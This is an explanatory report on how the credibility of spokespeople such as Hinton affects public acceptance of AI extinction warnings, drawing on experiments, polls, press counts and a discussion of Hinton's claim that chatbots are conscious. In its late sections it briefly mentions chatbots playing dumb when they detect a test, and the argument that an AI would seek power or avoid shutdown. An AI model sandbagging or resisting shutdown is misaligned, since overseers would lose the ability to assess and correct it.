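The frugal researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the wasteful one's averaged 0.07. Support for the recommended policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six, the difference was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

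Some of the fall in credibility is an artefact of the scale, which combined responses to six statements. One statement was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and anyone who had just read about the large house and the high bill could hardly agree. A swing from strong agreement to strong disagreement with that statement alone lowers the score by a third of a point. Trust in the researcher's expertise and sincerity therefore probably fell by less than the headline figure suggests.

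The small change in policy support is encouraging for a movement whose spokesperson has been discredited. Most people already have some opinion of a carbon tax, and learning that one of its advocates wastes electricity gives them little reason to change it. But the participants leaned liberal. About 40% called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, compared with 14% who called themselves conservative or extremely conservative, and on average they opposed none of the six policies. Attari and colleagues also say they don't know how long such effects last, or whether support in a survey leads to political action.

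A second experiment, with 1,772 participants, tested whether a hypocrite can regain credibility. Some participants read about a researcher who still flew all over the world or wasted energy at home. Others read about one who had cut down on this, either partly or drastically. Even partial reform raised the researcher's credibility to roughly that of a scientist with a small carbon footprint. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the comparison with the unreformed researcher is solid, but the ratings of scientists with a small footprint came from an earlier survey, which makes that comparison weaker.

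Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, resembles the reformed researcher, so on this evidence his past may do little harm to his credibility. Amodei and Altman are in a harder position because their companies still build AI. Audiences do excuse some behaviour, but not always the less harmful kind. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, an account of this line of research, reports that participants were more troubled by a researcher's home energy use than by flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suspect that many people excuse flying as part of the job.

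### Advocacy and party politics

Scientists often fear that recommending any policy will cost them their reputation for objectivity. John Kotcher, a communication researcher at George Mason University, told Eos that scientific culture puts "a lot of normative pressure" on people to avoid anything that looks like advocacy. He and his colleagues tested this fear by showing a nationally representative sample of American adults Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that in five cases out of six, the advocacy harmed neither the scientist's credibility nor that of the scientist's colleagues. The exception was support for nuclear power. *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017) reports that a general call for a "strong effort" against climate change did no damage.

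In the press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned against taking them as a "green light" to speak without thinking of the repercussions. Supporting a political party has much larger repercussions than supporting a policy.

Before the 2020 US presidential election, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of a sample of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half an announcement about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.63). It made Biden supporters slightly more confident that the journal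 was well informed but barely changed their view of its bias. It changed opinions of the two candidates little, if at all.

Zhang then offered the participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Among Trump supporters who had read about the redesign, 37% asked for the article from *Nature*. The share was 14 percentage points lower among Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement. While the Delta variant was spreading, some people turned down health information because of the journal's politics.

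Their opinions on climate change didn't measurably change. Zhang showed everybody a quotation, under *Nature*'s name, saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and reminded the first group of the endorsement. Trump supporters' belief in human-caused climate change fell by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a fall of more than about 0.14 is unlikely given the margin of error. The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations. They may have heard about climate change from many other sources and made up their minds long before, or many of them may already have believed too little for their belief to fall much, since Trump supporters in the comparison group were far more sceptical than Biden supporters.

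Individual scientists also lose credibility when they seem partisan. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed each of 1,704 Americans five invented academics. Each academic had a Twitter biography and a real tweet that made them look strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. Respondents rated each academic's credibility from 0 to 10, and the table shows how much lower the partisan academics scored than the neutral one.

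| Academic's apparent politics | Loss among all respondents | Loss among respondents of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 26% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 16% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 18% |
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 60% |

Respondents were more forgiving of their own side. Republicans found a moderately Republican academic 3% more credible than a neutral one, though even they found a strong Republican 12% less credible. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,000 new respondents. The gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats is harder to interpret, because the tweets dealt with different subjects and one subject may have been more off-putting than the other.

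Alabrese and colleagues also showed the profiles to 135 journalists, who found Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The drops for Democratic academics were only 5% and 2%, which could be chance. The difference between the parties probably reflects the large number of liberals among the journalists. A spokesperson can therefore lose the trust of half the public and still receive as many invitations to speak.

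Zhang sees no conflict with Kotcher's results. Donner had proposed a scale of advocacy, on which recommending a policy is fairly mild and telling people how to vote is close to the most extreme. The risk to a scientist's credibility should rise along the scale. If so, Hinton would risk little credibility by asking for independent evaluators to test AI models, but much more by endorsing a candidate. A private briefing for senators lies somewhere in between, and Republicans may see it as more partisan because Sanders convened it.

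The scale doesn't account for subjects that are already political. In an experiment with a nationally representative American sample, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, found that merely warning about a controversial risk sometimes changes what people assume about a scientist's politics and how credible they find the scientist. Liberals, for example, adjusted their guesses about the scientist's politics more when the scientist discussed the risks of marijuana than when the scientist discussed other subjects. AI safety doesn't clearly belong to either American party at present, but if it became tied to one, Hinton might acquire a party label by repeating what he has said since 2023.

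*Values in environmental research* reports two experiments which suggest that scientists who publicly acknowledge their values may lose credibility. The effect seems to depend partly on whether the audience shares those values and whether the scientist's conclusions fit them.

### Failed forecasts and age

Two of the most likely charges against Hinton are that his predictions have failed and that he is too old to understand the newest systems. None of these experiments directly tested either charge.

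An audience could see a missed forecast as a flaw in the evidence, which lowered ratings of Martinez's claim by about 0.6 points out of six, or as a sign of limited ability, which barely lowered them. There is no obvious way to tell which. A forecaster who admits an error also may not recover as the reformed climate researchers did, because they had changed their conduct to match advice that was sound all along, while a forecaster who revises a prediction concedes that the original was wrong.

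The closest evidence on age comes from Alabrese and colleagues, whose respondents found full professors more credible than assistant professors. It is only loosely relevant, because full professors have achieved more as well as lived longer, and respondents weren't told anyone's age. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, asked 1,005 American adults to choose between pairs of invented scientists for a local advisory board. The scientists differed in sex, race, party, field and employer, but not in age. Party and professional background influenced people's preferences most.

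Calling Hinton "past it" could do harm even though Barnes and colleagues found that other attacks on competence did not. His warnings, unlike a claim about foot powder, depend partly on keeping up with a fast-moving field, and his age gives people a reason, fair or not, to think that he can't.

### When the messenger hardly matters

In one experiment about AI, the choice of messenger made almost no difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI's effect on the environment, or none. Two favourable texts said AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and two unfavourable texts said adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each pair, one text cited a scientist or a scientific study and the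 other cited a news article.

Participants then said how they expected AI to affect the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised this by 20.4 points when it cited science and 20.7 when it cited the news. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. Brodeur and colleagues measured many other attitudes, and the source made a reliable difference to only one, the appeal of AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

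This is compatible with what happened to Martinez. Nobody had discredited the scientist or the news outlet, and the texts differed by only a few words. The news versions also reported researchers' figures, so both groups learned roughly that experts had calculated something. The scientist and the outlet were also much closer in standing than the commission and the high school class in Petty and colleagues' experiment.

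The unfavourable texts about electricity also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general, by 10.5 points on the same kind of scale. The identity of the messenger had almost no effect. If the same is true of other side issues, Hinton's remarks about them may influence what people think of AI as a whole, whatever they think of him.

The extinction warning depends more on its source than a figure for electricity use does. Anyone can picture Ireland's annual consumption, and other experts can check the calculation. A 10% to 20% chance of extinction is one man's judgement, so people have more reason to ask whose it is. Brodeur and colleagues' result therefore probably understates how much the messenger matters to the warning, though it is useful evidence that audiences don't always look first at who is speaking.

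### Whether damage spreads to other speakers

Zhang's experiment is the clearest measurement of spillover. Zhang asked how much people trusted American scientists in general, as well as *Nature*. Among Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement, trust that scientists were well informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and trust that they were unbiased fell by 0.16. These drops were about 15% and 25% as large as the corresponding drops for *Nature*.

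A single editorial reduced trust in a whole profession, and losses of that size over several scandals would add up. But Zhang doubts that the result applies widely, because people may see a journal as famous as *Nature* as more typical of science than an ordinary scientist. In Kotcher's experiment, most of the advocacy didn't harm the fictional scientist's colleagues, but it didn't harm the scientist either, so there was no harm to spread.

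Alabrese and colleagues had each respondent rate five academics in a row and checked whether a strongly partisan one affected the ratings of the next. They found very little carryover. This is mildly reassuring, but the five academics were strangers to one another with no common cause, so respondents had no reason to hold one responsible for another's tweets.

If *Nature* can damage trust in American scientists in general, a scandal involving Hinton could plausibly do more damage to trust in Bengio, because the two are much more closely linked. Headlines group them together as "godfathers of AI". A scandal about dishonesty would probably do more damage than one about politics. But Bengio also has his own reputation, and people who know it are somewhat less likely to judge him by his association with Hinton. The less famous signatories would be the most exposed, because the public knows them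 only as people who agree with Hinton.

### Invented scientists and famous ones

Researchers have good reason to use invented scientists such as Dr. Martinez. Nobody has heard of him, so any change in opinion must come from what the experimenter wrote about him. Many people already have an opinion of Hinton, and one more fact ought to make less difference to an opinion based on many. Zhang's data give this some support. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate lost two to three times as much trust on reading that it had endorsed Biden as those who already thought it had definitely endorsed someone. If that pattern holds for Hinton, a fault that everyone already associates with him will do him little further harm, but a surprising one could be serious.

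Fame does not reliably protect a messenger's credibility, however. Zhang reminded every participant that *Nature* is one of the most prestigious journals in the world, yet Trump supporters' trust in it fell by more standard deviations than belief in a stranger's claim did after any of the attacks in Barnes and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough, since trust in a source usually falls further than belief in what the source says. Attari and colleagues also described their researcher as eminent, with articles in *Science* and *Nature* going back to 1974, but a high energy bill still badly damaged his credibility.

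Real attacks on a famous person also differ from a sentence in a questionnaire. Newspapers repeat them for days or weeks, which should make them more damaging. But targets can respond, their colleagues can defend them, and readers can learn who is behind the attack and discount it. Martinez had no chance to explain his consultancy. These experiments also recorded reactions within minutes, so they can't show whether an accusation against a well-known scientist fades or does lasting damage to their reputation.

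None of these experiments varied who delivers an extinction warning, either. A fairly cheap experiment could address both gaps. Researchers could give people the argument about subgoals, attributing it to Hinton for some and to an unknown engineer for others, then tell half of each group the same discrediting claim about the speaker. Afterwards they would ask all participants how likely they thought the danger was and how much they trusted Bengio. The claim about Hinton would have to be true, which limits the choice. The researchers would also need to ask the same people again a month later.

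## Surveys and media counts of who is heard and believed

If the public worried about AI mainly because Geoffrey Hinton does, surveys should show that most people know his name and that those who trust scientists worry more than those who don't. Surveys are weaker evidence than experiments, because people who differ in one opinion usually differ in many others. But pollsters ask about real people such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, not invented ones like Dr. Martinez.

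### Whom the press quotes

Journalists relied on a small circle of AI researchers long before Hinton left Google. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often, between 1980 and September 2019, major news outlets mentioned each of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The ten most-mentioned academics in each country received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of all the academics received none. Within this highly cited group, academics with more citations didn't get more coverage, but those with industry ties did.

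Journalists told the researchers that this happens partly because reporters on deadline prefer sources who have given good quotes before. One British technology journalist admitted that "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Some reporters also reuse quotes from other outlets' articles, so a stray remark by Hinton in a single interview can appear in many newspapers.

Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, analysed Canadian newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, and the papers also relied disproportionately on Hinton. The most-cited critic of AI, the physicist Stephen Hawking, was mentioned 71 times. Bengio and Hinton were promoting AI in those years, so alarm was not why Canadian reporters first sought them out. Both were already established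 sources when they changed their message, and reporters might well keep consulting them if they changed it again.

The more recent counts include many more executives. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people the *New York Times* quoted on AI between January and March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues) counted speakers in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024 and found that scientists appeared almost as often as businesspeople.

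All these counts cover AI in general, and the latest ends six months before Hinton won the Nobel Prize. There seems to be no count of who delivers the extinction warning specifically. Horvathova's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* examines who presents AI as an existential threat in British news, but it is a close reading of selected articles, so it can't show what share of the warnings comes from Hinton. Coverage of the warning is probably at least as concentrated on a few people as coverage of AI as a whole.

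### How many people know the names

In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 American adults for their opinion of several technology executives. *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) reports that almost everyone knew of Musk. Verasight found lower recognition for two other executives, as reported in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026).

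| Executive | Not familiar | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2% | 34% | 47% | 16% |
| Sam Altman | 31% | 18% | 28% | 24% |
| Dario Amodei | 50% | 12% | 13% | 24% |

The true level of recognition may be lower, since people sometimes claim to know a name that only sounds familiar. About a fifth of Americans say they have heard of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* puts the real figure at 2.6% after strict checks. But when Caltech researchers included a fictional company, Moros, in a list of technology firms, only 1.8% of registered voters said they had heard of it. Perhaps more people mistakenly claim to know "effective altruism" because it consists of ordinary words. A personal name such as Sam Altman probably produces fewer false claims.

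No comparable poll seems to exist for Hinton or Bengio. The nearest substitute is Research!America's *Can You Name A Living Scientist?* (2026), in which 25% of American adults said they could, down from 33% a year earlier. Of those who gave a name, 24% chose the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and 13% chose Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious disease expert. Musk and Hawking, who died in 2018, each got 2%. Hinton and Bengio were not among the ten names listed. Since 2% of a quarter is half a percent, probably fewer than one American adult in 200 named Hinton.

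Many more people would recognise Geoffrey Hinton's name than could name him unprompted. Two months after his Nobel Prize, strangers were regularly asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant announced over the intercom that he was on board, according to the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). But the flight was to Toronto, where he is presumably more famous than in most places.

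Public opinion about AI hasn't obviously followed Hinton's fame either. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, after Hinton won his Nobel Prize, and then rose to 39% in 2026. This comparison is crude because much else happened in AI during those years.

If few people know who Hinton is, few can be worried about AI because they trust him. Many may have heard that "a Nobel Prize winner" or "experts" are alarmed without remembering who they are, and a scandal about Hinton would mean little to them. It would matter much more to the journalists and senators who do know him. They might repeat the warning less often, and the public might notice no other change.

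### Why people reject the warning

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In its first survey 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample the same question and had them explain their answers. In this sample 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted the dissenters' explanations into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

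| Theme | Share of dissenters |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of these themes concerned the people who had signed the statement, but the sentence that people were judging doesn't name any signatories. It does name pandemics and nuclear war, which prompts readers to compare priorities, and many dissenters explicitly mentioned those two dangers. The themes are therefore weak evidence that campaigners should worry less about their spokespeople and more about explaining why the danger can't wait.

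People also don't always know why they believe something. Rethink Priorities warned that the explanations might be rationalisations after the fact, and that some dissenters might find a new objection if someone answered the one they gave. Some of the students who marked down Martinez's claim over his consultancy fees would probably have talked about foot powder rather than the fees if asked why they doubted it. A person who thinks technology bosses exaggerate everything may instead say that climate change is more urgent, which sounds more considered.

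One reader of the study suggested that many people ask what people like them believe, so a cause represented largely by "nerdy white men" would put others off. The researchers replied that in their surveys, women were more supportive than men of regulating AI and of pausing its development. This is evidence against the suggestion but doesn't settle it, because women may have other reasons to be wary of AI, and might be warier still if more of the people warning about it were women.

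The study formally analysed only the dissenters' comments, which is its greatest limitation for judging reliance on famous names. Anyone who believes the warning because Hinton does would be among those who agreed, and many of that group's comments simply repeated that AI was a risk.

Later research also suggests that the message itself is a large part of the difficulty. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four messages about AI, drawn from 18 on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. Theme mattered more than style, and concrete risks worked better than appeals to consensus. These results should discourage campaigners from simply adding more eminent names to the same warning. But the method only ranks messages against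 one another, so even the weakest theme may persuade some people.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour campaigning on everyday harms, also see little evidence that prominent people's warnings have increased public interest in regulation. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. But people can worry about something without searching for it, and about 60% of the public told pollsters they were concerned about losing control of AI. Their paper also came out ten months before the alarm in Congress in September 2026.

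### Trust in the people who give the warning

Musk is a useful test because he is the best known of the people who warn about AI and is widely disliked. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults. One question quoted Musk's view that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether respondents trusted him to manage the risks. A majority didn't, though the warning made an impression on many respondents. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he warns about AI while building it.

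So people can take a warning seriously while distrusting the person who gives it. But this question made the two easy to separate, because believing Musk about a danger requires much less trust than leaving him in charge of it. In the same survey, respondents' opinions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, depended more on what they already thought of Musk than on the product.

More than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 distrusted each of the seven technology chief executives named in a CNBC poll, Common Dreams (2026) reported. TechSpot reported that 31% trusted Altman, 30% Musk and 24% Amodei. Amodei's score may be low partly because few people know him. In the Verasight poll, Americans who had an opinion of him were almost evenly split, whereas Altman had considerably more critics than admirers.

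Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, lists university researchers, international bodies and nonprofit researchers among the sources people trust for guidance on AI safety. One adult in five trusted nobody. This was most common among the 56% who opposed the continued development of AI as capable as human experts, either permanently or until it was shown to be safe and controllable, so their caution seems unlikely to rest mainly on faith in a spokesperson.

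Concern is also higher among people who know more about AI. Bryson Gillette tested what people knew about the abilities of current systems, then asked about superhuman AI. Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of low scorers. Some high scorers may have learned about both the systems and the danger from the same famous scientists, but they at least have some knowledge of their own to rely on.

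A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025 gives the best evidence against the idea that concern about AI depends on trust in scientists. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Yet 47.0% of Republicans and 48.7% of Democrats rated AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories. Among people who granted science little authority, 52.9% saw a high risk, compared with 48.4% of those who granted it a lot.

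If people worried about AI out of deference to scientists, the second of those figures should be higher. But the question was about risk in general, which many people take to mean lost jobs or false information. People who distrust science may also fear AI because scientists made it. The result is therefore better evidence of general unease about AI than of belief in the extinction warning, which has less support from everyday experience.

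Republicans and Democrats have begun to divide over AI companies. In Axios's annual reputation poll (2026), OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was still only 1 point, although the company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology. If OpenAI's gap keeps growing, Democrats may come to discount what Altman says about the dangers of AI, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI safety.

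### Before and after hearing the warning

Two studies measured opinions immediately before and after people heard the case for extinction risk. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) reports ten surveys of 50 people each, run for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, watched a video or read an article, and estimated it again. The videos included one of Musk giving a "last warning" and a CNN item about Hawking. The articles came from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

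The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The videos had a larger effect than the articles, which could mean that famous speakers help persuade people or that people respond more to video than to print. None of the videos listed featured an unknown speaker for comparison. The study also had no control group that saw something unrelated to AI, and participants who had just read that AI might kill everyone could easily guess that they were expected to raise their estimates.

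Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much less famous than Musk. In March 2026 he presented the book's argument at Harvard for about 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave to a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

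This change looks large partly because of the answer options. Respondents chose between ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. Answers changed most among the people who had known least about the subject.

| Knowledge of the subject before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
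|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table can't show whether newcomers moved most because of Soares's argument or because of his apparent authority. Few of them can have had much prior regard for him, and they were hearing his reasons for the first time, while the experts had heard them before. But newcomers were also the least able to judge what he said, and a published author on a Harvard stage looks authoritative even to someone who has never heard of him.

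The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 statement. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Only a randomised experiment, like the one about the campus exam, could separate the speaker's effect from the argument's.

### What AI experts know of the argument

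Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some reason to think that even researchers in the field may rely on famous names. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but few knew much about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about subgoals on which Hinton bases the extinction warning.

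According to the survey's summary, 21% had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The gap between concern and knowledge is therefore real but smaller than the summary suggests.

Many of the experts may know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the name. About 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Field also found that 43% were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data, though most people who train neural networks do some version of this.

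Still, vocabulary can't explain everything. If 77% or 78% think researchers should be concerned and only 51% expect these drives to emerge, at least a quarter of the experts must be concerned without accepting the central argument. They aren't necessarily deferring to Hinton, because "catastrophic risks" could include terrorists using AI to make weapons, and agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a weak commitment. Of the experts, 43% also said that people overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

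Experts who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Part of that correlation may come from how Field recruited participants. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in which Field took part, and safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry about the danger. Only about one in ten of the people who received the survey by email answered it, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

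Field also asked each expert to read one of four short texts: one by Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, and an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts measurably changed their opinions. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could have missed a modest effect. Field didn't ask whether Hinton, Bengio or anyone else had influenced the experts. On balance, the survey is better evidence that experts don't know the vocabulary of AI safety than that they got their concern from someone famous.

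## Hinton's claims about chatbot consciousness and his forecasts

Hinton has made two claims that could turn people against the extinction warning, although neither is part of it. He believes that today's chatbots are conscious, which many people find odd. In 2016 he also said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. That forecast failed, and his opponents seem to have used it against him much more than the claim about chatbots.

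### How Hinton argues that chatbots are conscious

Hinton denies the common view that the mind is a kind of inner theatre in which we privately watch our own sights and memories. He attributes this denial to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He explained his reasoning to Harry Lambert of the *New Statesman*, in an interview that the economist Tyler Cowen discussed in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* Hinton suggested that when people imagine a picnic on a sunny day, they don't see a picnic inside their heads. Instead, their perceptual system produces something in response to a demand for data. On this view there is "no mental stuff as opposed to physical stuff", and people differ from current AI in the range of input they receive.

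Hinton often says in lectures that people who describe a "subjective experience" are reporting what would have to be true for their perception to be correct. Someone may see little pink elephants floating in the room and know that there are none. On his account, when they call this a subjective experience, they mean that their perception is misleading them, and that if it weren't, the elephants would be there.

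He applies the same account to an imaginary chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Somebody secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, and the chatbot points in the wrong direction when it tries to point at an object. When it learns about the prism, it says that the object is straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using the phrase "subjective experience" exactly as people do.

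He gave another reason in June 2026, in the podcast interview on which Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* is based. He said that chatbots sometimes play dumb during tests or ask whether someone is testing them. Researchers then write that the chatbot was "aware that it was being tested", and Hinton said that in ordinary speech, being aware means being conscious.

Researchers' use of "aware" adds little to the argument, because they may mean it as loosely as people do when they say that a thermostat knows how warm a room is. The argument depends almost entirely on whether there is an inner theatre. If there isn't, the chatbot with the prism lacks nothing important that a person has, but if there is, the chatbot may be saying the right words without having the experience they describe.

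Behaviour during tests is better evidence of danger than of consciousness. A system that deliberately performs worse when it detects a test can hide its abilities, whether or not it feels anything.

### Objections and replies

Cowen accepts that people don't control their inner theatre and can't see clearly how it works, but he insists that they have one "of some kind". He quotes the science writer Philip Ball, who was surprised that Hinton seemed to think AI differs from the human mind only in scale. Ball wrote that cognitive scientists don't think about human cognition that way.

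The science fiction writer Ted Chiang objects to treating a chatbot's behaviour as evidence of consciousness. Believing that a language model is conscious, he argued in the *Atlantic*, is like believing that a very convincing deepfake is real. No detail of a video proves it genuine, because the viewer also needs to know where it came from. A chatbot has learned to continue human writing, which is full of people describing their experiences, so it would probably make similar remarks about itself whether or not it was conscious.

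The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point after Hinton told a conference in New York that AI companies were creating new beings. Marcus thinks the companies are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Marcus also quoted Pope Leo XIV and concluded that the Pope seemed to understand AI better than Hinton.

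Hinton says it is "complete nonsense" to call chatbots "stochastic parrots" that string words together without understanding them, because nobody can answer a question without understanding it. He compares his critics to the people who rejected Copernicus and Darwin because they wanted humans to be special. He also says the popular idea of consciousness is as wrong as the belief that God designed people.

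Neither reply answers Chiang's objection. A chatbot might understand a question, in the sense that it can use the information in it, without experiencing anything. And people who want to feel special would resist Hinton's claim whether or not it was true. The prism example is a better answer, but it persuades only those who already agree that using the words correctly is all there is to having the experience.

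Philosophers haven't settled whether chatbots are conscious, so Hinton may be right, but listeners have little reason to defer to him on a question so far from his field.

### A belief he tries to keep quiet about

In the June interview, Hinton said of chatbots, "I believe they're already conscious", but added that he doesn't talk about it much because "that puts people off from the other safety messages" (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI consciousness*).

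Such a belief is hard for a famous person to keep in the background. The same interview covered unemployment, corporate self-regulation and the loss of reliable information, but the headline and opening paragraphs were about conscious chatbots. Hinton is also partly to blame, because about a week earlier he had built his talk in New York around the idea that AI companies are making new "beings", a word that raises the question of whether they feel anything.

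His public position has also become bolder. He told Lambert in 2023 that consciousness was a "pre-scientific concept". *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reports that he told *60 Minutes* that autumn that he expected AI to become self-aware in time. By 2026 he thought it already had. These views aren't necessarily inconsistent, since the systems had changed a great deal in between. But a critic can easily quote his 2023 remark about the concept of consciousness against his later claim that chatbots are conscious.

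Hinton's claim that chatbots are conscious has already confused the case for taking AI seriously. Lichtenberg wrote that the matter is much less urgent if AI isn't the new kind of being Hinton thinks it is. Anyone who accepts that and, like most people, doesn't believe chatbots are conscious can feel entitled to ignore the risk of extinction.

Hinton's views on the mind led Cowen to a broader complaint that people worried about AI rely on one-sentence statements, signatures and authority. He thought it fair to ask what those authorities believe and "whether that should impress us". The question is reasonable whenever campaigners ask the public to trust Hinton's judgement instead of considering his argument.

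### Why the extinction warning doesn't need conscious machines

Hinton's argument about subgoals does not involve feelings. In a public conversation in July 2025, transcribed in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he gave the example that someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. An AI agent must also work out such intermediate steps, and gaining power or staying switched on would help with almost any task. People don't assume that a chess program feels fear when it defends its king in much the same way.

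Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a sympathetic essay, argues that a system can reason its way to self-preservation even if nobody has settled whether it has experiences. Cowen, who is not a strong believer in AI doom, reached the same conclusion. He asked why, even if people have something inside that machines lack, that should make dangerous AI hard to imagine. He thought Hinton's views on the mind oddly weakened Hinton's own case.

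Hinton had encouraged the confusion. When Lambert asked him for the best argument against his position on the risk, Hinton answered that it was "all a question of whether" ChatGPT understands what it is saying. Cowen took him to mean that the danger depends on sentient understanding, which is a much bigger claim than the warning requires. A system would need some understanding to plan a takeover, but Hinton defines understanding as updating what one knows, and a machine could do that without being conscious.

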